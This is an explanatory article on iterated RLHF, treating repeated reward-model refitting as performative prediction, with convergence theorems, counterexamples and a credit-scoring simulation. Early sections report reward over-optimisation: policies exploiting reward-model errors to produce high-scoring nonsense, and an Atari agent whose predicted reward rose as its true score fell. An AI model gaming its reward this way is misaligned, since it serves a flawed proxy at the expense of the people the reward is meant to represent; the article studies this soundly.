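# When repeated refitting of a reward model converges

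## Why is refitting a reward model a feedback loop?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. It suits tasks for which nobody can write down a rule that separates good answers from bad ones, such as being helpful or striking the right tone. Developers collect comparisons between answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. They then train the language model, called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT and describes it as now part of post-training, the many-stage process that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant.

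Many developers repeat these steps. They collect new comparisons of answers from the newly trained policy, refit the reward model to those comparisons, and train the policy again. This creates a feedback loop because the reward model determines how the policy answers, and those answers become training material for the next reward model. The loop may or may not reach a point where another refit changes nothing. Performative prediction, a branch of machine learning theory about models that alter the data they later train on, provides terms for describing when it does.

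### From preference pairs to a policy

The basic unit of data is a preference pair: a prompt x, two responses to it, and a judge's verdict on which is better. Write y_w for the winner and y_l for the loser. The reward model r_φ(x, y), with parameters φ, returns one number for a prompt and a response. To connect these numbers to verdicts, most teams use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of pairwise contests:

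P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r_φ(x, y) − r_φ(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means choosing φ to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average over all pairs of

ℓ(x, y_w, y_l; φ) = −log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l)).

The loss is about 0.05 when the winner scores 3 points higher than the loser and about 3.05 when it scores 3 points lower, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

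The policy π then trains against the finished reward model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, give the usual objective, which the policy should make as large as possible:

J(π) = E[r_φ(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here E is the average over prompts and the policy's responses. The reference policy π_ref is normally the model after supervised training on example answers, before this stage begins. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π gives more probability to responses that π_ref would rarely produce. The KL coefficient τ, which many papers call β, sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_ref. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that without this penalty, training can exploit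 errors in the reward model and end in nonsensical text with a high score.

If the policy could be any distribution over responses at all, the objective would have an exact solution:

π_φ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r_φ(x, y)/τ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. The proof is short. Take the logarithm of this formula, solve it for r_φ, and substitute the result into the objective. For each prompt the objective becomes τ · log Z(x) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_φ). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π_φ. So π_φ is the best policy, and the only one.

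The formula divides the scores by τ, so a smaller τ makes the trained policy more sensitive to any change in them. If π_ref produces two responses equally often and their scores differ by 1, then with τ = 1 the trained policy produces the higher-scored one e times as often as the other, about 73% against 27%. With τ = 0.1, the ratio is e^10, or roughly 22,000 to 1.

### Why teams refit

The first reward model is trained on pairs of responses from the early policy, but the next step is meant to change that policy. As the policy gets better at earning reward, its responses differ more from those in the pairs. Chaudhari and colleagues note that the early policy's outputs mostly deserve low rewards, so the reward model is least reliable at the top of its scale, which is where optimization takes the policy.

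*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the same point in statistical terms. It describes parameters estimated on the first policy's responses as an inconsistent estimate of the parameters that suit a later policy, which means that collecting more pairs from the first policy would not eliminate the error.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), researchers froze a fully trained reward model for Atari games and trained a new agent from scratch against it. The predicted reward kept rising while the actual game score fell sharply.

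Refitting is the obvious remedy because it supplies judgments of what the policy now writes, but it also creates a problem. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a reward model trained on old data is likely to generalize badly, but one trained on samples from the current policy is vulnerable to "auto-induced distributional shift", a change in the data that the training system itself causes.

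### One round of iterated RLHF, and how common it is

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) presents the repeated procedure as an algorithm. One round runs as follows.

1. For each prompt, sample two responses from the current policy.
2. Have judges mark the better response in each pair. (In their simulation, a much larger "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters stands in for people.)
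3. Assemble the training set, from the new pairs alone or from new and old pairs together.
4. Train a reward model on it with the Bradley–Terry loss, starting from the same initial checkpoint as in every other round. The team can use this model alone or average it with its predecessors.
5. Train the policy against the result with a KL penalty, starting from the original supervised model, from the latest policy, or from a blend.

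Wolf and colleagues run four such rounds, each with preferences on 1,000 prompts. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes offline, periodic and online RLHF. Offline RLHF is a single pass. Periodic RLHF refits at intervals, in that paper after every 25,600 choices (400 batches of 64). Online RLHF adjusts the reward model and the policy slightly after every batch, so it has no separate rounds.

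It is hard to say how many developers do this, because the evidence here is statements by people who know the field rather than counts. Wolf and colleagues speak of "widespread adoption in industry", but they support this with the same three references that they cite for RLHF in general. Gauthier and colleagues write that state-of-the-art pipelines have shifted toward iterating, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook from August 2026, describes the production pipeline as "rarely a single pass".

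*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta built 15 successive versions of the chat models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, beginning in January 2024. After each release, the team gathered conversations with the new model, had annotators compare responses, trained Bradley–Terry reward models on the comparisons, and used those reward models to train the next version. Lambert describes purchased preference data as arriving in weekly deliveries over perhaps six weeks, and mentions the 14 stages of data collection behind Meta's Llama 2.

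Other teams never refit their reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe published in September, takes all its rewards from an existing open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and uses a public preference dataset only for its prompts. Cost is one reason not to refit. Lambert puts a smaller data contract at about $500,000, and *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) calls repeated collection of preferences on the current policy's responses "often intractable for human annotators". It seems that large developers with their own products and annotators do refit, while many smaller teams borrow a reward model and leave it unchanged.

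### Models that change their own data

Credit scoring is the standard example of performative prediction. A bank's model estimates that an applicant is likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank later retrains the model on repayment records from loans whose terms depended on the old scores. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical framework for this situation.

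Its central object is the distribution map D(φ), the rule that assigns to each model, with parameters φ, the distribution of data that results from deploying it. Ordinary machine learning is the special case in which D(φ) is the same for every φ. Let ℓ(z; φ) be the loss of the model on a data point z. Repeated risk minimization is then the habit of always refitting to the latest data, with an exact minimization each time:

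φ_{t+1} = argmin over φ′ of E[ℓ(z; φ′)], with z drawn from D(φ_t).

Each refitting step selects the new model, φ′, that best fits the data induced by the old model, φ_t. A model is performatively stable if this step returns it unchanged, meaning it is already the best fit to the data it induces. A performative optimum is the model with the lowest value of E[ℓ(z; φ)] when z comes from D(φ). Here φ appears in both the loss and the data distribution, so the minimization accounts for the model's own effect on the data.

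Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin that the two can differ. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the chance of heads is 1/2 + (μ + εφ)X, where μ is the coin's natural bias and ε measures how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. The forecast is 1/2 + φX, and the loss is the squared error. If φ_t is in use, the best refit is μ + εφ_t. With μ = 0.2, ε = 0.2 and a starting value of φ = 0, the successive refits are 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, converging to the stable point μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25.

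The performative optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε), or one third. At that value, the forecast overstates the coin's bias, but it also makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. The expected squared error is 0.1833, compared with 0.1875 at the stable point. Refitting never reaches this optimum because each refit treats the data as fixed.

In the coin example, repeated refitting converges because the data respond only weakly to the forecast. Perdomo and colleagues prove a similar result more generally, for losses that are smooth and curve upward in every direction.

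### Refitting as repeated risk minimization

To put RLHF in this form, let the deployed model be the reward model. No customer ever needs to use it; "deploying" it means training a policy against it. The distribution D(φ) is then the judged output of π_φ. To draw one data point from it, take a prompt x from a fixed pool, sample two responses y and y′ from π_φ, and ask a judge which is better. The probability of the result is a product:

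p(x) · π_φ(y|x) · π_φ(y′|x) · P(verdict | x, y, y′).

The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss from above, and one round of refitting is

φ_{t+1} = G(φ_t), where G(φ) = argmin over φ′ of E[−log σ(r_φ′(x, y_w) − r_φ′(x, y_l))], with the pairs drawn from D(φ).

The closed-form solution makes the policy a function of φ, so the policy is no longer a separate unknown. The map G combines every step between one reward model and the next (policy training, sampling and judging). The loop settles when it reaches a φ with G(φ) = φ.

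Gauthier and colleagues keep both sets of parameters and treat the system as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move while anticipating the other's reply. They say standard iterated RLHF lacks this anticipation because policy training treats the current reward model as fixed and ignores how the policy's outputs will affect the next refit. Repeated risk minimization describes this procedure.

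A bank wants accurate predictions for their own sake, whereas RLHF uses the reward model to train a policy to give good responses. The prediction loss in the definitions measures only how well the reward model predicts verdicts on that policy's responses, so it can be low even when the responses are poor.

### What the map leaves out

The map G is defined using an exact minimizer, as if data were unlimited, but Wolf and colleagues train each reward model for five passes over a finite dataset. The online method of Asghari and colleagues takes one small step per batch. This is closer to a variant that Perdomo and colleagues call repeated gradient descent, in which each round takes a single gradient step.

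It also assumes that the policy reaches π_φ. In practice the policy is a neural network trained for a limited time (6,000 optimization steps in the experiments of Wolf and colleagues), and the result can depend on its starting point. If each round starts from the previous policy, D depends on more than the current φ.

The reference policy may also change. Gauthier and colleagues point out that practical algorithms can apply the KL penalty against the previous round's policy, and Nie and colleagues use a running average of earlier checkpoints. If every round uses the previous round's policy as the reference and trains to the optimum, the closed form gives a policy after t rounds proportional to π_ref · exp((r_1 + … + r_t)/τ), where r_1 to r_t are the reward models from those rounds. Scores from reward models retired long ago would therefore still affect the data.

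G also simplifies the process by using only the newest pairs in each refit. Wolf and colleagues treat this as one of three options, alongside keeping all pairs and keeping a sample of constant size. In Asghari and colleagues' periodic version, each refit uses every choice so far, and both networks restart from their initial parameters. If the batches are equal in size, the newest one makes up only 1/t of the training set in round t, so each new policy influences the fit less than the one before.

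Finally, the judges must stay the same. Perdomo and colleagues require that the map D not change over time, so the same model deployed on two different dates has to induce the same data. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe this as an environment without memory, which reacts to every model as though it were the first one deployed. A frozen AI judge fits this description, at least for a fixed prompt and pair, but it is not obvious that human annotators do.

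### Changed responses and changed judgments

The product formula for D(φ) shows two ways a reward model could affect its successor's data. The model can change the responses, through π_φ, or the verdict that a given pair receives.

If a reward model overrates long answers, the next policy writes longer ones, and judges who used to compare short answers with medium ones now compare long answers with very long ones. If the judges would still give any particular pair the same verdict, only the responses have changed. Refitting then changes φ because the training set contains different responses, and the size of the change depends on whether one setting of φ can match the judges on both the old responses and the new ones. But after months of reading long answers, the judges may start to find short ones curt and reject some they once preferred. In that case their new judgments contradict their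 old ones, and no reward model that scores only the prompt and the response can fit both.

Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish two similar effects in the loan example. A higher interest rate changes the outcome for an applicant whose file has not changed, which corresponds to a changed judgment. Customers may also alter their payment patterns to earn a better score, which corresponds to changed inputs. The second parallel is only a loose one, because a customer who games the score weakens the link between the file and the risk of default, whereas a judge with fixed standards gives the same verdict on a pair however it was produced.

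Most formal work on iterated RLHF assumes that only the responses change, not the preferences used to label them. This holds in Wolf and colleagues' simulations because one frozen gold model supplies every label. Whether it holds for human judges is an open question, and Lambert's list of unresolved problems with preference data includes how repeated labelling shifts a person's own preferences.

Verdicts can also change because developers decide to change the questions annotators answer. Nie and colleagues report that these questions evolved during the Meta project, partly in response to model failures and partly because the product gained new capabilities such as image generation. A revision prompted by the current model's failures is arguably part of the loop, and a distribution map could include it if the same failures always led to the same revision. But new product features arrive on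 a schedule unrelated to φ, and after they arrive the same reward model would induce different data than it did before.

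## What does the convergence theorem say, and why does each condition matter?

In the coin example, each refit removes four fifths of the remaining distance to the stable point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges to a single stable point whenever the data shift little enough in response to the model, relative to the curvature of the loss. The proof is short and uses each condition at one identifiable step. For each condition, a small counterexample shows that refitting may not converge to a single stable point when only that condition is violated.

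### Three constants and one inequality

The sensitivity, ε, compares a change in the model with the change in the data that it causes. Perdomo and colleagues measure the change in the model by the ordinary distance between parameter vectors, ‖φ − φ′‖. For the data they use the Wasserstein-1 distance, W₁, or earth mover's distance. To find it, treat one distribution as a heap of sand and look for the cheapest way to carry the sand until the heap has the shape of the other distribution. W₁ is the average distance that the sand travels. If every data point shifts by 3 in the same direction, W₁ is 3. If only a tenth of the points shift by 3 and the rest stay put, it is at most 0.3. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if

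W₁(D(φ), D(φ′)) ≤ ε · ‖φ − φ′‖ for all φ and φ′.

Joint smoothness, β, concerns the gradient ∇ℓ(z; φ), the vector of slopes of the loss at data point z with respect to each parameter. The gradient may change by at most β per unit of change in the parameters, and by at most β per unit of change in the data:

‖∇ℓ(z; φ) − ∇ℓ(z; φ′)‖ ≤ β‖φ − φ′‖ and ‖∇ℓ(z; φ) − ∇ℓ(z′; φ)‖ ≤ β‖z − z′‖.

Strong convexity, γ, requires the loss to rise above each of its tangents at least as fast as a parabola does:

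ℓ(z; φ) ≥ ℓ(z; φ′) + ∇ℓ(z; φ′)·(φ − φ′) + (γ/2)‖φ − φ′‖².

In one dimension, strong convexity with constant γ means the second derivative of the loss never drops below γ. The function φ² has γ = 2, and a straight line has γ = 0, so the line is convex but not strongly convex. With many parameters, the bound has to hold in every direction, so a single direction in which the loss is flat makes γ = 0.

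For a loss and a distribution map with these constants, Theorem 3.5 of Perdomo and colleagues states that

‖G(φ) − G(φ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) · ‖φ − φ′‖.

If ε is smaller than γ/β, the factor εβ/γ is below 1 and the refit map G is a contraction. Repeated risk minimization then converges from any starting model to the only performatively stable point. In the coin example, the squared loss has β = γ = 2, so the factor is ε = 0.2, the fraction of the distance that remained after each refit.

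### How the proof works

Let a = G(φ) and b = G(φ′) be the results of refitting two reward models, φ and φ′, each on the data it induces. Let f be the average loss over D(φ) and f′ the average loss over D(φ′). Then a minimizes f, and b minimizes f′.

Strong convexity limits how far apart a and b can be. Applying it to f in both directions gives

f(a) − f(b) ≥ ∇f(b)·(a − b) + (γ/2)‖a − b‖²,

f(b) − f(a) ≥ (γ/2)‖a − b‖².

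The lower line has no gradient term because a already minimizes f. Adding the lines leaves γ‖a − b‖² ≤ ∇f(b)·(b − a). Since b minimizes f′, the gradient ∇f′(b) is zero, and subtracting it from ∇f(b) changes nothing. (If b sits on the edge of the allowed parameters, ∇f′(b) need not be zero, but subtracting it can only make the right-hand side larger.) So

γ‖a − b‖ ≤ ‖∇f(b) − ∇f′(b)‖.

In physical terms, b rests at the bottom of a bowl with curvature γ. New data push on b, and its resting point moves by at most the force of that push divided by γ.

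Smoothness and sensitivity limit the difference between the two gradients, which average the same function, ∇ℓ(z; b), over different data. Smoothness means that moving one data point a distance s changes the function's value by at most βs. Sensitivity means that D(φ′) can be turned into D(φ) by moving the data an average distance of at most ε‖φ − φ′‖. The two averages therefore differ by at most εβ‖φ − φ′‖, and dividing by γ gives the inequality in the theorem.

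The rest follows from Banach's fixed-point theorem, a standard result about contractions. If q = εβ/γ is below 1, each refit changes the parameters by at most q times as much as the previous refit did. The sizes of these changes then have a finite sum, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … does, so the parameters converge to a limit that refitting doesn't change. There can't be two such points, because G would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged.

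The proof works under a slightly weaker condition than the theorem assumes. Perdomo and colleagues define strong convexity for the loss at every data point, but the proof uses it only for f, the average loss over all the induced data. This difference matters for a model with thousands of parameters, which a large and varied set of comparisons might determine even though a single comparison between two answers can't.

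### Which β matters, and in what units

Joint smoothness uses one β to bound how fast the gradient changes with both the parameter and the data, but the proof needs only the bound for the data. The theorem can therefore fail to apply even when refitting converges. For example, suppose the loss is ½(φ − 0.1z)² and deploying φ makes every data point z equal to 1 + 5φ. The gradient is φ − 0.1z, which changes by 1 per unit of φ and by 0.1 per unit of z, so β must be 1 to cover both. With γ = 1 and ε = 5, the factor εβ/γ is 5, and the theorem as stated does not guarantee convergence. But refitting to the data produced by φ gives 0.1 + 0.5φ, so each refit halves the distance between any two values of φ. The proof gives this same factor of 0.5 if 0.1 replaces β.

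Measuring the same data in units ten times as large would also have solved the problem. The data would then move by 0.5 per unit of φ and the gradient would change by 1 per unit of data, so the theorem would apply as written.

Changing the units of the parameters also changes the separate constants. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) work through the case in which every parameter value doubles. The sensitivity ε and the gradient's dependence on the data both halve, and γ falls to a quarter, so the ratio stays the same. A developer who measures a small ε for a reward model therefore learns nothing about convergence without also measuring the other two constants in the same units.

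### How fast the refits close in

After t refits, the distance to the stable point is at most q^t times the initial distance. The theorem holds whether q is small or just below 1, but convergence takes many more refits when q is close to 1.

| εβ/γ | Distance left after 4 refits | After 10 refits | Refits until 1% is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.1% | 7 |
| 0.9 | 66% | 35% | 44 |
| 0.99 | 96% | 90% | 459 |

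These figures are upper bounds, so a particular loop may converge faster. In practice, Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds, and Meta built 15 successive versions of its character models. At a factor of 0.99, even 15 refits could leave 86% of the initial distance.

Small changes between rounds are weak evidence that the reward model is close to the stable point. The same inequality implies that the remaining distance is at most q/(1 − q) times the size of the latest change. At q = 0.5, the remaining distance is no larger than the latest change. It can be nine times as large at q = 0.9 and 99 times as large at q = 0.99, so a team that stops when its reward model has nearly stopped changing may still be far from the stable point.

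Refits can also converge while alternating above and below the limit. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe a forecast of travel time on a road, where predicting a slow trip keeps drivers away and makes the trip faster, and predicting a fast trip does the opposite. Suppose the usual trip takes 30 minutes, and each minute the forecast differs from 30 moves the actual time half a minute in the other direction. Starting from a forecast of 40 minutes, the refits are 25, 32.5, 28.75 and so on. They overshoot 30 every time but still converge to it, because each overshoot is half the size of the one before.

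### A loss that does not curve

Repeated refitting produces a cycle if the overshooting doesn't shrink from one refit to the next. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is smooth and convex but has no curvature. The model has one parameter φ between −1 and 1, its loss is βyφ, and deploying it makes every outcome y equal to εφ.

If φ = 1 is deployed, the outcomes become ε and the loss becomes βεφ′, which is minimized at −1. Deploying −1 changes the outcomes to −ε, so the next refit is 1. The refits alternate between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is. Even starting at 0.001 gives −1 on the first refit. The stable point is 0, where the loss is zero for every parameter, but refitting reaches it only by starting there. When the loss is a straight line with nonzero slope, its minimizer is at one end of the parameter range, so a tiny change in the data can move it to the other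 end.

With the curved term (γ/2)φ² added to the loss, the best refit to φ is −(εβ/γ)φ, as long as that lies between −1 and 1. With β = 1, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, the refits from 1 are −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on, toward 0. If γ is instead 0.05, the curvature is too weak for the refits to converge. Starting from 0.1, they are −0.2, 0.4 and −0.8, then they reach the ends of the interval and alternate between 1 and −1 again.

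This failure does not occur in ordinary supervised learning. Perdomo and colleagues point out that on a fixed dataset, strong convexity generally makes optimization faster, but an optimizer can eventually reach the lowest loss with convexity alone. When the data change in response to the model, repeated refitting may never converge without strong convexity.

### A gradient that jumps

Refitting can fail to converge on a strongly convex loss if the gradient can change abruptly. Perdomo and colleagues show this with the loss C·max(−1, yφ) + (γ/2)(φ − 1)², again with y = εφ. The squared term makes the loss strongly convex, but its gradient jumps where yφ passes −1. For a large enough C, refitting alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε).

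Suppose γ = 1, ε = 0.1 and C = 40, and the deployed φ is 2, so that y = 0.2. The first term outweighs the squared term, so the loss falls as φ decreases, until yφ reaches −1 at φ = −5. Below −5 the first term is flat and the squared term, whose minimum is at 1, keeps growing, so the refit is −5. Now y = −0.5, and the loss falls as φ increases until the first term goes flat at 2, so the next refit is 2 again. There is a stable point at 0.2, but refits that start near it move away, because each one multiplies the distance from it by 4.

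The proof uses smoothness to bound how much a shift in the data can change the loss gradient. Sensitivity keeps the shift small, but without smoothness even a small shift can change the gradient a lot.

### Data that react too strongly

The squared loss (y − φ)² has β = γ, so γ/β is 1. Perdomo and colleagues let the outcome be y = 1 + εφ, so the best refit to the outcomes φ produces is also 1 + εφ. With ε = 0.5, refits starting from 0 give 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching the stable point at 2. With ε = 1, they give 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and no stable point exists. With ε = 2, they give 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. A stable point exists at −1, but refitting from any other start moves away from it.

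β equals γ in this loss, so it tests the threshold only at 1. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use another loss, −βzφ + (γ/2)φ² with z = 1 + εφ, for which the best refit is (β/γ)(1 + εφ). Each refit multiplies the distance between two models by exactly εβ/γ for any β at least as large as γ, so the theorem's bound can't be lowered.

Both examples let the parameters grow without limit. If φ has to stay between 0 and 10, the refits for ε = 2 run 1, 3, 7, 10, 10, and the loop settles only because it reached the limit. A different limit would have produced a different stable point, so settling at the edge of the allowed range is weak evidence that ε was small enough.

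A distribution map can also have no finite ε. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model is a number φ between 0 and 1 with the squared loss (y − φ)². The outcome is always 0 if φ is at least 1/2 and always 1 if φ is below 1/2. Models at 0.499 and 0.501 are almost identical, but the outcomes they induce differ by 1. Deploying 1 makes every outcome 0, so the refit is 0, and deploying 0 makes every outcome 1, so the refit is 1. No model is the best fit to its own data, but a performative optimum still exists at 1/2, with a loss of 0.25.

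The missing stable point in this example comes from the jump in the distribution map. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that a stable point always exists if the loss is convex and continuous, the set of allowed parameters is closed and bounded, and D has finite sensitivity, however large. The linear loss meets those conditions and has a stable point at 0. Existence therefore requires weaker conditions than convergence, but a developer who can only refit the model gains little from a stable point that refitting never reaches.

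### What "necessary" means

Perdomo and colleagues call their conditions necessary as well as sufficient. They are necessary in the sense that, for each condition, there is a counterexample that lacks only that condition and on which refitting fails to converge. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel write in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* that when sensitivity is measured by distance between parameters, the loss has to be strongly convex and smooth, because refitting will otherwise diverge for some problems. Someone who knows only a problem's ε, β and γ therefore can't guarantee convergence beyond the threshold, but this doesn't mean refitting fails on every problem beyond it.

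Refitting can converge even when the theorem's conditions fail. If the reaction in the linear example is reversed, so that deploying φ makes the outcomes −εφ, the best refit to 0.3 is 1 and the best refit to 1 is also 1. The loop then converges after one round, even though the loss has no curvature. High sensitivity can also be harmless. For example, each data point might have an outcome y, whose distribution never changes, and a feature x that becomes 100φ when the model is deployed. The sensitivity is 100, but if the loss is (y − φ)², it doesn't depend on x, so the first refit already gives the final answer.

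So a failed condition leaves the question open. Weaker theorems cover some of the cases beyond the threshold, and experiments can speak to others.

### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested their theorem on a simulated bank. They started from a public credit dataset on Kaggle and kept 18,357 records with ten features each. About 45% of the records came from people who had defaulted. The bank fits a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability of default. The team added a regularization term, (γ/2)‖φ‖² with γ = 1000/18,357, to make the loss strongly convex.

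Applicants can change three of the features: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open, and how many real estate loans they hold. Each applicant weighs a lower score against a penalty of ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε) for moving from the true features x to new features x′. Applicants do best by shifting each of the three features by −ε times the bank's weight on it. The records produced under two versions of the bank's model therefore differ by at most ε times the distance between the models, so ε is also the sensitivity in the theorem.

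Whether an applicant defaults does not depend on these changes. According to the code of WhyNot, the software package containing the simulator, applicants in this experiment also return to their original features before each new response, so the bank's earlier models have no lasting effect. The bank sees all the records in every round, which removes sampling error.

The team ran exact refitting with ε at 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000, and calculated that only 0.01 met the condition that ε be smaller than γ/β. Refitting converged within a few rounds at small values and diverged when ε was too large. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues later used the same simulator at ε = 100 and found the stable point by refitting until convergence, so the breakdown evidently lies between 100 and 1,000. They put β at 4.72 and γ at 0.054 on the original records, which gives a threshold of about 0.011. Refitting therefore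 converged at ε = 100 even though that is roughly 9,000 times the sensitivity the theorem allows.

This is probably partly because γ includes only the curvature from the regularization term. The logistic loss can be almost flat for an applicant whom the model classifies very confidently, so it adds nothing to a bound that has to hold everywhere. Its average over the actual applicants will still have some curvature in most directions.

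The simulation is good evidence that the threshold can be very conservative. It is weaker evidence about real applicants, because the team wrote the rule for how the simulated applicants react. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how a real population's data change as an institution deploys one model after another.

### One gradient step per round

Exact minimization in every round is expensive, so Perdomo and colleagues also analyzed repeated gradient descent, the single-step variant:

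φ_{t+1} = φ_t − η · E[∇ℓ(z; φ_t)], with z drawn from D(φ_t) and η the step size.

An earlier proof that repeated gradient descent converges required a smaller sensitivity ε than exact refitting does. Even for very small steps, ε had to be below γ/(β + γ), and it remained open whether this stricter condition was necessary. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that it is not. With a suitable step size, repeated gradient descent converges whenever ε is smaller than γ/β, provided that the stable point is not on the edge of the allowed parameter set. When ε is at or above γ/β, there are problems on which repeated gradient descent fails for every choice of step sizes, however small.

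Gradient descent is slower, though. For β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.5, each exact refit at least halves the distance to the stable point, while the step size used in the proof guarantees a reduction of only 5% per step. Matching the guaranteed reduction from one refit therefore takes about 14 steps, and each step requires new data from the model just deployed. In the credit simulation, none of the tested values of ε met the original condition for gradient descent, but the method still converged at the small ones.

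### Finite data, and what it means for text

Everything so far assumes that the developer sees the whole distribution D(φ). With a finite sample, each refit also reflects random variation in that sample, so the parameters can't settle on an exact point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the parameters come within a chosen distance δ of the stable point and then stay near it. This result requires the stricter condition ε < γ/(2β).

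The 2 comes from sampling error. The developer collects enough data for the sample to lie within εδ of the true distribution in W₁. As long as the model is farther than δ from the stable point, this error is no larger than the shift the model causes. The error and the shift together are at most twice that shift, so the factor εβ/γ becomes 2εβ/γ.

For that accuracy, the sample size in the theorem grows in proportion to (1/(εδ))^m, where m is the number of dimensions of a data point. If εδ is 0.1, the sample size is on the order of 10^m, ignoring constants, so three dimensions would take about a thousand data points. The credit records, which have ten features and an outcome, would take about 10^11.

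Text has no natural dimension, so applying the theorem would first require representing each comparison as a vector. If that vector had 1,000 entries, the theorem would require on the order of 10^1000 comparisons per refit, whereas Asghari and colleagues refit after every 25,600 choices. The theorem therefore gives no usable guarantee for language models, even if a reward model met all the other conditions.

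The huge sample size comes more from the method of proof than from refitting itself. The theorem requires the sample to resemble the true distribution in every respect that W₁ can detect, whereas fitting a model only requires good estimates of the average gradient. The formula also requires a larger sample when ε is smaller, which suggests the same thing, because data that hardly react to the model should make the problem easier.

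Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoid the exponential growth by analyzing stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters after each data point. They also assume that the average squared size of the gradient is bounded near the best fit and grows at most quadratically away from it. If the developer redeploys after every update, which they call greedy deployment, the expected squared distance to the stable point falls in proportion to 1/k after k updates, and the exponent doesn't depend on the dimension of the data. Greedy deployment resembles online RLHF.

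The alternative, lazy deployment, makes a growing number of updates on data from one deployed model before replacing it, which is closer to periodic refitting. It needs far fewer deployments than greedy deployment but more data. To bring the expected squared distance down to 0.0001, greedy deployment takes on the order of 10,000 data points and as many deployments. If the number of updates between deployments grows with the square of the round number, lazy deployment takes about 100 deployments and a million data points, again ignoring constants. For RLHF, where every deployment means training a policy, having fewer deployments could be worth the extra data.

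Both versions still require smoothness, strong convexity and ε < γ/β. In the bound for greedy deployment, γ − εβ replaces the γ used in ordinary stochastic gradient descent, so the guaranteed progress per update shrinks toward zero as ε approaches γ/β. In the credit simulation, lazy deployment clearly outperformed greedy deployment when the data reacted strongly to the model (ε = 100, far outside the proven range), and it improved further when the team collected more data between deployments.

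## Is a neural reward model's loss strongly convex and smooth?

The condition ε < γ/β is useful only if γ is above zero and β is finite. Both constants come from the loss, so they depend on how the reward model turns its parameters into scores. The loss is convex but flat in some directions if developers train only the model's last layer, and it isn't convex if they train the whole network.

### A linear head on frozen features

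In a typical reward model, a pretrained language model turns the prompt x and the response y into a feature vector, h(x, y), and a last layer, the head, turns that vector into a score. In the easiest case, developers freeze the language model and fit only the head's weights, φ, so r_φ(x, y) = φ·h(x, y). Gauthier and colleagues did this to save computation in an experiment with DeBERTa-v3-base, a small pretrained text model.

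For one comparison, let d = h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l) be the winner's features minus the loser's, and let m = φ·d be the margin, the winner's lead in score. The loss is −log σ(m). Its first derivative with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)), and its second is σ′(m) = σ(m)(1 − σ(m)). The margin changes by d per unit of φ, so the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the parameters, is σ′(m) · d dᵀ. Averaged over all comparisons, it is

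H(φ) = E[σ′(φ·d) · d dᵀ].

The curvature in the direction of a unit vector u is then

uᵀH(φ)u = E[σ′(φ·d) · (u·d)²].

This is never negative, so the loss is convex. Strong convexity also requires this quantity to stay above a single positive constant γ for every u and every allowed φ.

Swapping the winner and the loser reverses the sign of d, which changes neither factor in the formula. So at a given φ, the curvature depends on which responses the judges compare, not on which one they prefer. The policy therefore partly determines γ.

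The loss on a single comparison is curved only along that comparison's d, so no head with two or more weights meets Perdomo and colleagues' definition of strong convexity, which applies to each data point separately. The average loss can still be strongly convex, which is enough for the proof.

### Directions with no curvature

Some features, such as the prompt's topic or length, take the same value for every response to a prompt. They cancel in d, so the loss is flat in the directions of their weights, and refitting may return any values for those weights. This is harmless because changing them adds the same amount to every score for a prompt, which leaves π_φ and the next batch of data unchanged.

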